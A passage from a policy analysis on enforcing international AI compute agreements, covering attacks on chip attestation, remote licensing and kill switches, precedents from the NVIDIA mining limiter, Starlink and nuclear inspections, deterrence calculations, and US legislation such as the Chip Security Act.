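TEE.fail also undermined NVIDIA's attestation without extracting a key from a GPU. After forging the main processor's evidence, the researchers presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They could then run GPU workloads without any protection and still pass the check. A passing reply is therefore still good evidence that a genuine GPU exists somewhere, but it no longer shows that the GPU belongs to the server being checked or that the server is running the approved program.

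With an Intel key extracted from one machine, Chuang and colleagues could sign false reports for other machines. A verifier could limit this by registering each server's certificate and accepting it for that server only. The company would then have to extract keys from all 1,250 of its servers. Even if it bought a new $1,000 set of equipment for each server, this would cost $1.25 million, or $125 per AI chip, plus labour. That is close to the low end of the range in the invented example, even though the company would have to open every server.

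Intel and AMD both replied that their products do not defend against such attacks. Intel said its memory encryption does not cover WireTap and Battering RAM, and it did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the third attack. AMD does not plan to fix it, according to AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). These replies make sense for cloud providers, who guard their own buildings, but in enforcement the party guarding the building is the one under suspicion. The vendors are in effect telling governments not to use these products against an operator who holds the hardware.

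A vendor may still act on an attack it considers out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* records fixes released in December 2025 for a separate flaw that also required physical access. Intel says an optional integrity mode on newer processors can add protection against attacks like Battering RAM. TEE.fail looks harder to fix. Intel moved to a weaker form of memory encryption to protect up to 1 TB of memory instead of 512 MB, and it has indicated that no update can change the encryption hardware in current processors. Chuang and colleagues therefore expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

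Some services have reportedly responded by accepting only processors in known, secure buildings. This is a sensible fix for a cloud customer, but it does not help a government that cannot trust the building's operator.

Research published since then has extended confidential computing to larger systems without closing this gap. Ansari's April 2026 survey describes confidential computing as unable to cover several GPUs working together. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (August 2026) describes a system that also encrypts the links between GPUs, which brings it closer to what a large training run needs. But the verifier must still combine the GPU's report with one from Intel's TDX, which TEE.fail broke. *PAL*M* (2026), a design for attesting to the properties of AI models, also relies on TDX and explicitly excludes physical attacks.

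### Three real cases of remote restriction

No maker has publicly tried to lock data-centre AI chips against a determined operator, so the practical evidence comes from other devices. Remote denial plausibly holds up better when a device needs continuing service from its controller than when it can work alone. Three well-known cases provide a rough test of this hypothesis.

In February 2021 NVIDIA launched the RTX 3060, a graphics card for gamers, with a limiter that roughly halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum but didn't slow games. NVIDIA said a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the firmware would prevent anyone from removing the limiter. Within weeks, the company released a test driver that accidentally removed it on some cards. NVIDIA brought out more cards with a limiter that May, but by August a mining program had recovered about 70% of their full mining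 speed. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full mining speed on most of the limited cards.

The limiter had held, at least in part, for a little over 14 months. Miners could download the solution without opening their cards, so the cost per card was close to zero. In February 2022 a hacking group called Lapsus$ also stole data from NVIDIA and tried to extort the company into removing the limiter. The group leaked two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates, which criminals then used to disguise malware as NVIDIA software. Those certificates were for Windows programs rather than GPU firmware, but the theft shows that a leading chip maker can lose control of signing keys.

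The second case is a theft from a John Deere dealership in Melitopol, an occupied city in Ukraine. CNN reported in May 2022 that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million, some of which went to Chechnya, more than 1,000 km away. The dealership tracked the machines by GPS and locked them remotely, so the thieves could not start the combine harvesters. The engines and other parts were undamaged, so the thieves could still sell them as spares. CNN's source, a Ukrainian businessman, believed that they had also found consultants in Russia to get around the lock. It is not publicly known whether the consultants succeeded. Suitable software may well have been available to them, since Motherboard had reported in 2017 that American farmers were repairing John Deere tractors with unofficial software from Eastern Europe.

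The third case is Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. In October 2025 SpaceX announced that it had disabled more than 2,500 terminals near suspected scam centres in Myanmar, where criminal groups run online fraud from guarded compounds. The compounds kept their computers and staff, and could look for another internet connection or for new terminals that SpaceX had not yet identified. There is no public sign that anyone got a disabled terminal back online without SpaceX, and it is hard to see how they could, because even if users take a terminal apart and rewrite its software, the satellites still have to accept its signal.

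Starlink and the mining limiter fit the hypothesis well. A Starlink terminal is useless without the satellites, and SpaceX's block appears to have held. A graphics card needs nothing from NVIDIA once it has a working driver, and the block failed. SpaceX could also detect terminals more easily, because they have to contact its network to work, whereas a graphics card can mine for years without NVIDIA knowing where it is.

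The farm machinery fits this pattern less well. A harvester can cut wheat without any help from the dealer, yet the lock worked, at least for the first few weeks. Most likely, the thieves did not expect it and left the machines connected, so the command arrived. If they had disconnected the machines before the dealership acted, the command would probably have failed. The number of devices may also matter. Anyone who unlocked the mining limiter could use the result on millions of cards, which made a lot of research worthwhile, while the thieves had 27 pieces of machinery to unlock.

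Three cases can't prove much, particularly since all of them made the news and the people trying to get around the restrictions had very different skills. But the cases do suggest two additions to the hypothesis. A lock on a device that can work alone may still hold if it takes the operator by surprise, and it is more likely to fail if one workaround unlocks many devices.

### Which side of the line an AI chip falls on

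Today, a company that owns AI chips such as H100s can train a model on them once they are installed, without further contact with NVIDIA or any government. Losing access to repairs would take years to have much effect. Like the graphics card, the H100 can run independently, but it has no limiter to defeat.

The company also differs from the thieves in Ukraine because it expects the government to act and can disconnect its chips beforehand. It has 10,000 identical devices, so a shared flaw would be very valuable to it. The mining limiter, a discouraging precedent, is therefore the most relevant of the three cases.

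A licence check would make the chip depend on an outside party, but less than a satellite terminal depends on SpaceX. SpaceX provides a satellite connection that users cannot make themselves, whereas a licensing authority provides only permission. The chip still does all the useful work inside the company's building, so the company no longer needs the authority if it can make the chip skip the check. A licence enforced by firmware could therefore fail in the same way as the mining limiter, when someone finds one flaw and shares it. If it lasted only as long as the limiter did, it would fail well before the chips became obsolete.

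A licence could include a key that unlocks part of the chip's firmware, rather than only granting permission. This would help against an operator who can only skip checks, but one who copied the unlocked firmware out of the chip would have it permanently. By contrast, a user cannot store a satellite connection, which SpaceX has to supply continuously.

Embedded locks would not create that kind of dependence either, but they could make removing the check from each chip so expensive that the lack of dependence no longer matters in practice. That seems achievable against smugglers, and perhaps against a secret company project, if the locks do not share a flaw. It is much less certain against a state.

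The surest way to make a company dependent is to keep the chips in someone else's building and let the company use them over a network. Like a Starlink customer, the company would lose service when the provider closed its account, and it would have no chip to open or firmware to alter to restore access. But the provider would have physical custody of the chips, so this only works if the government can rely on the provider, or on the provider's host state, to cut the company off.

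## Responding to a serious violation with and without access to the chips

Parties to an agreement that covers hundreds of thousands of chips will breach it often, mostly in trivial ways. A cloud provider might file its chip count a week late, or a technician might move a server and forget to update the register. A letter with a deadline is enough for these breaches, and access to the chips hardly matters. The prohibited training run on 10,000 chips is more serious because it is large, probably deliberate and likely to finish soon.

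The size at which a training run counts as a serious violation depends on the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists four proposals that would ban training runs above a fixed size, with the limit at 10^24 operations in one, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. On 10,000 H100s at 40% of peak speed, a run passes 10^24 in about three days and 10^25 in about a month, but would need almost eight years to reach 10^27. The company's 30-day run is therefore a gross violation under the strictest proposal but well within the limit under the two loosest.

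The strictest limit comes from a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who want to prevent anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would let anyone keep the equivalent of 16 H100 chips without monitoring. The researchers estimate that 16 H100s would take two years to reach 10^24 operations, so a single misplaced chip would not be an emergency even under their rules.

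Intent is harder to judge, since a late report may hide something and a large run may result from a misunderstanding about permits. The MIRI draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits aims at superintelligence, so the verifier doesn't have to prove intent. But this treats a careless laboratory like a determined one. The operator's response when challenged is probably a better guide, because an operator who made an honest mistake usually gains by pausing the run and opening the records.

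The draft gives an accused country 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. In 36 hours, 10,000 H100s perform about 5 × 10^23 operations, half the draft's limit. In five days they perform 1.7 × 10^24, so a run that began on the day of the complaint would break the limit before the explanation was due. Scher and colleagues chose five days because AI moves faster than chemical weapons programmes, for which the equivalent deadline is ten days, but they concede that even five days may be too long.

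### The steps of a response

In the example, the host country has turned the inspectors away, and the government can only send or withhold messages. The table compares the government's options with those it would have if the host country later admitted a team authorized to switch off and remove machines. A team allowed only to look around could do much less.

| Step | Remote means only | With physical access |
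|---|---|---|
| Confirm the violation | Request signed replies from the chips; check licence and sales records | Count the chips, examine the running code, question staff |
| Stop the run | Refuse new licences or send a kill command, if the chips support either | Cut the power and check that the hardware is off |
| Secure evidence | Keep the verifier's own records; ask the operator to preserve the rest | Copy disks, training logs, invoices and entry records |
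| Prevent resumption | Keep refusing licences; block repairs and new deliveries | Seal the machines, remove the chips or destroy them |
| Restore compliance | Issue licences again, for shorter periods or on stricter terms | Return the chips in batches and inspect how the operator uses them |

The government already has the whistleblower's evidence to help confirm the violation, and satellite images can add a little. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts. They cite a program that recognised every data centre above that size in a sample of satellite images but missed all four below it. The company's building is therefore just about large enough to find from space, if nobody has tried to hide it. But satellite images cannot show what the chips are computing, which an inspector at a terminal can check directly.

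A team in the building can easily stop the run. It can open the circuit breakers, watch the fans stop, and make sure the batteries and backup generators are off. From a distance, the government would have to rely on an expired licence, because an operator can hardly prove over a network that its chips are idle.

Before cutting the power, the team should make the job save its current state as evidence of how far the run had got, because the chips' main memory goes blank without power. Copying a 2 TB model at 1 GB per second takes a little over half an hour. Even if the run continued during that time, the chips would do less than 1% of the 10^24 operations that the draft allows. Logs and invoices can show who ordered the run and whether the company has chips elsewhere. A remote verifier has only its own records, such as licence requests, and the operator can delete everything else.

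Preventing the company from resuming takes more work. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kg, so the company's 1,250 servers weigh roughly 160 tonnes. If two people need half an hour to remove one server, 20 pairs would need about 31 hours of work to clear the building. A team in a hurry could take the network switches first, since the chips cannot train a large model together without them, but switches are easier to replace than chips. Applying seals is quicker still, but they only show whether someone has broken them. The team could store the chips under guard and return them to the owner later. Destroying them would avoid the need for a guard but make any mistake permanent.

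One advantage of remote enforcement at this stage is that a refused licence still applies after the operator has moved the chips, whereas inspectors can't seal chips they can't find. Aarne and Petrie describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government reports chips as lost while secretly using them in another data centre. The loss matters much less if the verifier can show that it has refused licences for those chips. Neither remote enforcement nor inspection can recover a copy of the trained model that has already left the data centre.

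Restoring compliance depends partly on trust. Aarne and Petrie point out that discovering one secret data centre would make everyone wonder whether there were others. They suggest the offender could accept more intrusive inspections for a time to make up for it. If the verifier had only remote means, the company could accept daily licences, which would limit the chips the verifier knows about but do little to settle doubts about any others.

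### Cutting the power as a last resort

A power cut works regardless of what is inside the chip. It stops an H100 even if the licence check is broken or missing, and a stolen signing key does not help the operator.

Koopmanschap and Barten base part of their case for enforceable agreements on the ability to shut the chips down. They divide enforcement into preventing prohibited uses of monitored chips, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the first part to be solvable because a complete shutdown remains reliable even if every monitoring method leaves doubts. When the chips are gathered in monitored facilities, someone can cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. Cameras, power measurements and controls on the chips then mainly help avoid a shutdown, so that permitted work can continue.

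The argument is convincing for facilities where inspectors are already present. It applies much less to the company in the example, because a single switch is only useful to someone who can reach it. Koopmanschap and Barten leave out questions of sovereignty and do not analyse what should follow a detected violation. The host state could cut the grid connection from outside the building, but it would then have to deal with the generators, and in this example it is the party that refused entry.

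Under Article VII of the MIRI draft, an operator must power off a facility's hardware if the treaty's technical body decides that it cannot get enough assurance about how the hardware is used. Inspectors on site, or another method that the body approves, must then continually verify that the hardware stays off. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, so a company with confusing or incomplete records cannot keep training while experts argue about them.

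The words "another method" leave room for remote checks, and the same article lists remote deactivation among the tools available to the treaty's governing council. But Scher and colleagues do not think remote methods are ready. They expect owners to exploit security flaws in current chips or decline the firmware updates that remote control would need. For now, they see a choice between continuous on-site monitoring and switching the chips off. The rule also works only if the operator obeys it. If an operator keeps the chips running and refuses entry, the draft's remaining options are sanctions and, ultimately, force.

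### The argument against relying on software alone

Limiting enforcement to software removes the right-hand column of the table. The argument that this matters most in the worst cases has three premises:

1. A graded response, which starts with mild measures and moves to severe ones, needs a credible last step.
2. Remote denial works only while the control built into the chip is intact.
3. The worst violators are the most likely to have removed or bypassed that control.

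If all three are true, software-only enforcement is weakest against the most serious violations, and the verifier has no other options when that enforcement fails.

The first premise rests on the idea that an operator can ignore a warning if the only consequence is another warning. Scher and colleagues accept this reasoning and want limited military strikes to remain available as a last resort, after all diplomacy has failed. The premise seems right, but the most severe response does not have to involve the chips. A company that depends on foreign customers may fear losing its bank accounts more than losing a data centre. The premise therefore shows only that the scheme needs some severe measure that the operator cannot block. Software-only enforcement would have to rely on a non-software measure for this.

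Supporters of licensing would dispute the second premise, or at least its importance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* presents offline licences as a pause button for AI development, and this is accurate as long as the licence check stays intact. Petrie notes that physical attacks may be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, so even if the operator can break the check on some, the rest might stay locked.

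Scher and Thiergart offer a demanding standard for such partial success. Because the violators they have in mind have ample resources, they want enforcement to raise the cost of a violation by orders of magnitude, for example by making a prohibited run take more than 100 times as long. If speed is proportional to the number of chips, the lock would have to hold on more than 99% of the company's chips to slow the run that much. If it held on 95%, the other 500 chips would finish the 30-day run in 600 days, which might still be long enough for other measures to work. If it held on only 30%, the run would take 43 days.

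The second premise also has an exception, because a government can sabotage a machine that has no built-in control. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, malicious software that destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges in 2010. The United States and Israel reportedly developed it together. But such an attack depends on finding a flaw and getting the code into the building, so few governments would want to rely on it as their standard response.

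For the third premise, Aarne and Petrie observe that the actors most likely to misuse AI are also the least likely to give in to sanctions and pressure. They also argue that if only selected data centres have enforcement, someone willing to break the rules openly would be willing to move the work to chips without the controls. Both points are reasoning about motives, and nobody has data on violators of AI agreements. Some dangerous violators will be badly prepared. A manager who starts a forbidden run to beat a competitor may never have thought about the licence check, and preparing 10,000 chips for a violation takes time and may attract attention.

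Still, a weak tendency is enough to cause trouble. Suppose that 90 out of 100 violators act on impulse and 10 have planned carefully, and that 5% of the impulsive ones and 80% of the planners can defeat the lock. The lock then works in 87 or 88 cases out of 100, but it stops only two of the ten planners. If the planners also run the most dangerous projects, the overall success rate is a poor measure of how much safety the lock provides.

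### What a violator stands to lose

An illustrative calculation shows how deterrence depends on how reliably the government can disable the chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in mid-2025, so the company's 10,000 chips are worth about $312 million. Suppose the chance of detection is 80% and the company loses the full value of its chips if the government disables them. If disabling works 30% of the time, the expected loss is 0.8 × 0.3 × $312 million, or about $75 million. If it works 95% of the time, the expected loss is about $237 million. A company that expects to gain $150 million from the run would go ahead in the first case but not in the second. It would break even if disabling worked about 60% of the time.

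The 30% and 95% are invented figures. The 30% is for a remote lock that a capable operator has probably defeated, and the 95% is for a team inside the building. A remote lock might work as well as the team against a smuggler with no laboratory.

Outside penalties, such as fines or frozen assets, can make up for an unreliable lock. The table shows how large a penalty the company would have to expect if its violation were detected, assuming the government can always collect it.

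| | Disabling works 30% of the time | Disabling works 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss from disabled chips | $75 million | $237 million |
| Penalty needed to deter a gain of $150 million | $94 million | None |
| Penalty needed to deter a gain of $400 million | $406 million | $204 million |

A penalty of $94 million is realistic for a company with assets abroad, so software and sanctions together could deter a violation for the smaller gain as well as physical access could. If the government could collect only half the time, the penalty would have to be $188 million. For the larger gain, even the team in the building would not be enough to deter a violation without a penalty.

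The calculation also assumes that the company keeps its gain after the government disables the chips. If the government disables them early enough to ruin the run, the company loses that gain, and the break-even success rate falls from 60% to about 41%. This favours whichever method is faster. A 30% success rate would still leave the company about $39 million ahead on average.

Money is a poor measure if the violator is a state that believes it is in a race for military power. Aarne and Petrie model this case with two rival blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If an open race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, breaking the agreement first is better than keeping it only if 1.5 × 0.9 × the chance of winning is greater than 1, so the chance must be above 74%. If victory is worth 2, a 56% chance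 is enough.

In this model, the response matters because it limits the violator's head start. If the other bloc notices quickly and can react, the violator's chance of winning stays close to 50%. Aarne and Petrie worry about locks that bind everyone, because a bloc that has secretly learned to bypass them can get ahead while its rivals are still trying to unlock their own chips. For this reason, they suspect that agreements based on verification alone would be more stable. They assume that defeat by a rival is no better than a catastrophe, which they admit is unrealistic. A state that minded defeat less would find cheating more tempting.

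### Arguments for staying outside the building

Speed is a good reason to use remote controls. Sastry and colleagues see significant downsides to remote enforcement and think it may be justified only if the expected harm is extremely high, but they suggest it might suit cases that need rapid action. If the company's licences last a day, the government can stop a chip with a working licence check within a day by refusing to renew its licence. Inspectors need permission to enter the country, transport and someone to let them in. Even with a cooperative host, a few days' delay would let a run on 10,000 chips pass 10^24 operations. It therefore makes sense to refuse licences immediately and send inspectors afterwards. But this settles only what the government should try first, and the argument in the three premises concerns the options that remain when that has failed.

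Sanctions and supply cut-offs can also be imposed without access to the chips, and as the deterrence example shows, they can provide much of the pressure needed against a company. The MIRI draft puts trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council before any use of force. But these measures can come too late. A ban on new chips barely affects a training run that will finish within a month, and a state that has prepared for sanctions may already have decided that the model is worth enduring them.

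A more fundamental objection is that physical action may start a war, since without the host country's consent it means a raid or an air strike. The MIRI draft would authorise "Protective Actions", including sabotage, seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware, and the parties would promise not to treat them as aggression. The state under attack might well see them as aggression anyway, especially if it had never signed the treaty or had already broken it. Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025 as one precedent.

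This objection uses the first premise to argue against physical enforcement. If the violator has nuclear weapons, it may not believe that anyone will bomb its data centres, in which case the threat is not a credible last step. Under the MIRI draft, the governing council would at first consist of the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so a finding against either country would seem to need that country's agreement. A government might be more willing to use a remote lock, because refusing a licence kills nobody and the government can reverse it the next day.

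Physical access is also possible only at sites that someone has found. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates that companies have produced about 20 million advanced AI chips and that researchers can trace 15.7 million of them to an owner. They think many of the others are traceable too, but that around a million may remain unaccounted for. They cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if the owners actively conceal them. Licences would still apply to such a facility if its chips were built to require them.

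Finally, a host country can refuse to admit inspectors or expel them later. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) puts methods that need the suspected country's approval in a separate category for this reason. For the company in the example, a remote lock might be the only option. It is fairer to ask what inspectors leave behind if they are admitted but later have to leave than to compare a lock that may fail with inspectors who may never get in. Arms control offers some evidence on what they leave behind.

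### Seals, cameras and destroyed weapons

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world, uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals, according to figures Scher and colleagues quote. This equipment is inside the buildings it monitors, so it is less remote than a message to a chip. But the country still controls the building and the material, and the agency has no power to take the material away. The cases therefore test what monitoring achieves without custody of the material.

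In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon, and IAEA inspectors monitored the site with seals and cameras. The sealed material included about 8,000 spent fuel rods containing enough plutonium for several weapons. In December 2002 North Korea broke the seals, disabled the cameras and ordered the inspectors to leave. The world knew within days, but the rods had never left the country. In 2003 North Korea announced that it had extracted the plutonium, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear device.

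The monitoring raised an alarm, as its designers intended, and the freeze kept the rods out of use for eight years. But neither could stop North Korea from taking the rods once its government had decided to. An alarm is also less useful when the violator can move quickly. North Korea's first nuclear test came almost four years after it broke the seals, but a company with 10,000 idle H100s could pass 10^24 operations three days after breaking a seal, which would leave diplomats little time to respond.

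Iran's case shows how a gap in monitoring can limit later checks. In June 2022, after the IAEA's board criticised it, Iran removed 27 cameras installed under the 2015 nuclear deal. About 40 others, covered by Iran's basic inspection agreement, kept running. Iran had already been withholding recordings from the 2015 deal's cameras since February 2021. The agency's director, Rafael Grossi, warned that within a few weeks the agency would be unable to piece together what had happened. The agency later reported that it had lost track of how many centrifuges and centrifuge parts Iran had made, and that new cameras could not fill in the missing period.

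The same would happen to a verifier whose messages to a data centre went unanswered for months. Even if the chips came back online with perfect signatures, the verifier would not know what they had done in the meantime, and 10,000 H100s could perform about 10^25 operations in each missing month. Seals on the breakers that were still intact after the gap would be good evidence that the chips had stayed off, although seals would not stop a determined operator either.

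Iraq shows the advantage of taking custody of weapons. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council set up a special commission, UNSCOM, to oversee the destruction of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Between 1992 and 1994, its teams supervised the disposal of most of the declared chemical arsenal at a large site near Samarra. In all, UNSCOM accounted for the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions and about 690 tonnes of chemical agents. When cooperation broke down, the inspectors left, and the United States and Britain bombed Iraq in December 1998. Iraq could not recover the weapons that had already been destroyed, whereas North Korea still had its fuel rods, ready for use, after inspectors left.

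Iraq had also secretly destroyed some of its weapons in the summer of 1991. When it admitted this the following year, the commission could not simply accept the claim, and inspectors spent years digging up fragments and comparing them with incomplete records. Much of the destruction was real, but it earned Iraq little trust because nobody from outside had seen it. A company that destroyed its own chips and sent photographs to a foreign government would face the same disbelief.

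These results took a military defeat and severe sanctions, and Iraq still obstructed the inspectors repeatedly. No government is likely to create such conditions for the sake of one company's data centre, and a major power would not accept them.

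## How much power to disable chips states and makers accept

Remote controls on chips need consent years before they are used, whereas inspectors need a government's consent on the day they arrive. Makers have to build the controls into the chips, and customers have to buy those chips, before anyone breaks a rule. A rule-maker who demands too much power to disable chips may get none, because makers could defeat the proposal or customers could buy elsewhere.

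### Location, licence or command

Rules for AI chips can demand roughly three levels of control. A chip may have to report its location, have an unexpired licence to run, or be disabled on command.

| Rule | What the authority gains | What a mistake costs an honest operator | What a thief could do with the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report location | Evidence that a chip is near its declared site, or has gone silent | An inquiry, and perhaps delayed deliveries | Fake a chip's location, or find out where chips are |
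| Licence to run | Power to stop a chip, even a disconnected one, when its licence expires | A shutdown, after some days to appeal | Keep chips running that should have stopped |
| Disabling on command | Power to stop a connected chip within seconds | A shutdown without warning | Stop chips that should be running |

A location report does not by itself stop anyone from using a chip, but mistakes do little harm if the only response is a letter to the owner of every silent chip. Refusing all those owners a licence would do much more harm, because honest owners held about ten of every eleven silent chips in the earlier example.

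Licences and kill commands both give the authority power over chip owners that it could misuse in an unrelated dispute. A three-day licence gives an owner up to three days to object before the chips stop. A kill command gives no time, and someone who stole its key could shut down every connected chip in a country before the authority noticed. Its only advantage over a licence is speed, and it works only against operators who stay connected. That advantage seems too small to justify the added risk, since the operators who most need stopping are the most likely to disconnect.

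The effect on sales depends on the buyer. Suppose a cloud company rents out 10,000 chips at $2 per hour each and expects a 2% chance each year of a wrongful shutdown lasting a week. The shutdown would cost about $3.4 million in lost rent, so the expected loss is about $67,000 a year, which is trivial compared with the $312 million the chips cost. A small discount would persuade this company to accept the lock. For a defence ministry, no discount would make up for the risk, because a foreign government is most likely to stop the chips during a crisis, when the ministry needs them most.

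Makers risk losing sales as well as paying to run the controls, and even a few lost customers would matter more to NVIDIA than the cost of landmark servers. According to Maggie Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, NVIDIA earned $2.4 billion from less-advanced chips sold to China in the three months to October 2026. That sum would pay for a network of landmark servers for about 190 years at the top estimate of $12.5 million a year.

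### What the Chip Security Act would require

US lawmakers have so far chosen to verify where chips are located. Republican congressman Bill Huizenga introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. In June he proposed adding a version of it to the annual defence bill in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026).

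Under the June text, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI chips sent abroad or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must provide a reliable way to check whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", which includes any country under a US arms embargo. It could be a delay-based location check with a trusted landmark server, a periodic on-site audit, or a periodic statement from a reliable company that keeps the chips under its continuous control. An exporter might therefore comply without changing the chip.

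The text addresses disabling in a rule of construction, a clause on how courts and officials should read the rest. Under this clause, nothing in the section directs the Secretary of Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". But the clause doesn't ban such a requirement, and the same list of rules preserves the Secretary's other export-control powers, so a future Secretary could try to require a kill switch under those. That would invite a lawsuit, and the clause would help the companies suing.

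Earlier drafts went further towards disabling chips. A July 2025 mark-up of the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) includes a study of methods "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips, though the study appears to be marked for deletion. It is missing from the August 2025 version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (Huizenga, 2025). That version obliged Commerce to require any improved mechanisms it identified, but the June 2026 text only permits Commerce to do so. Over a year of drafting, the sponsors moved from controlling chips towards locating them.

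The penalties fall on people and companies. A breach would count as a violation of existing export-control law, and Commerce could keep a record of each chip's location and current user. It could also require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after allowing reasonable time for repairs. That is a sensible way to handle chips that stop confirming their location, but Commerce would still have no way to disable a chip it knew had been smuggled.

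Some provisions could weaken the Act further. Commerce could waive any requirement if it found that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness, conflicted with national security, and left a problem with foreign-made chips that other export powers had failed to solve. It would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification. The Act also appears to cover only chips exported or transferred after the rules take effect, so it would not cover the 10,000 chips in the prohibited training run unless their owner moved or sold them.

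The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that Commerce would need only about ten more employees and $12 million over 2026–2031. This does not include what makers would spend on the mechanisms. Conditions attached to an export licence do not count as mandates under US budget law, so the office had no reason to estimate their cost. Ten people can process reports from companies but cannot visit many data centres, so Commerce would have to rely heavily on signed statements and automatic checks.

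The Act was close to becoming law in early December 2026. The Senate's defence bill already contained it in November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval that negotiators needed to include it in the final bill. Eastland reports that the text had changed little, but Congress had not published or passed the final bill. If the Act became law at the end of December, Commerce would have until late July 2027 to report on suitable mechanisms and until the end of 2027 to require them. Its first study of stronger mechanisms would be due a year later, and it would then have two more years to require any of them.

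The June text requires the study of stronger mechanisms to estimate what it would cost to tamper with chips or get around the mechanisms at scale. This estimate would be useful to any designer of locks, because the cost per chip largely determines whether a lock can hold against an operator with thousands of chips. There is very little public research on this cost.

### A licence to operate

Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the Act, plans to go further with a 2027 bill on licences to operate. Infobae reports that each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting.

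Whether Foster's proposal works could depend on what a chip needs a licence to do. If it needs one only to join a network, an operator who stays off outside networks never needs a licence and could still train a model inside a single building. If it needs one to compute, a disconnected chip would stop working when its licence expired. Foster has announced that he intends to introduce a bill but has not released a text, so it could take either form.

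A licence would let Commerce disable a diverted chip as well as find it, but makers would have to do far more. A company can begin on-site audits within months, whereas a licence check that could withstand a capable operator probably needs new hardware.

Foster would also have to decide whether chips in the United States need licences. The Chip Security Act places no requirements on them. Exempting them again would make the bill easier to pass, but foreign buyers would see that the US government could disable everyone else's chips while nobody could disable those of its own companies. American cloud companies would probably object if their chips needed a government signature every few days to keep working. But any international agreement would have to cover chips in the United States, since the US could hardly ask China to accept controls that it refuses itself.

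### The power to end a rental

Commerce found another way to gain control in November 2026, and it needs no new hardware. Many Chinese companies rent AI chips in data centres outside China because they cannot legally buy them. The provider owns the chips and controls the building, so it can close a customer's account within minutes, a power nobody has over a company that runs its own chips.

According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had previously advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside export controls, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Its new rule restricts how data centres, including foreign-owned ones, may use the chips after export.

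The rule applies when a data centre gives a company based in China, or in another country on a restricted list, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit values, or nearly 16,000 units, so the limit is about 750 H100s. Developers commonly train on 16-bit values, which an H100 processes at a peak of roughly 10^15 operations per second. At 40% of that speed, 750 H100s would take about 39 days to reach 10^24 operations, the strictest proposed limit for a training run. They would need about 400 days to do what 10,000 chips do in a month.

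A customer might try to stay below the limit by renting 700 chips from each of 14 data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule counts data centres together if they share computing resources or workloads. A training run spread over all 14 would exceed the limit. Separate jobs might not, and officials would have to determine from outside whether the jobs were separate.

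The rule can also cover chips already installed if their use changes. The owner then needs permission from Commerce, and exporters must warn their customers of this. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), providers that already serve such companies must obtain a licence within 90 days or face restrictions on future exports. The government thus puts pressure on providers, which need more chips, and providers can cut off the customers that depend on them.

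This is the same kind of dependence that made Starlink's block effective, but it works only while the provider values future chips more than its current customers. A provider that earned most of its income from Chinese companies might choose to keep the customers. NVIDIA seems to have seen this risk. ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, citing CNBC, reports that NVIDIA told customers it would not sell to any company renting more than half of its GPUs to Chinese companies.

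The rule may also weaken some of the control it relies on. A Chinese company that rents 10,000 chips in Malaysia can lose access to them in an afternoon. If the rule drives the company to buy smuggled or Chinese-made chips instead, no foreign provider can cut it off. Supporters of the rule can reply that disconnection comes too late if the customer finishes training first, because it can keep the trained model. They are right when the customer's purpose is hidden. But if the provider can observe the customer's work, a licensed rental that the provider can end would give the government more control than a ban.

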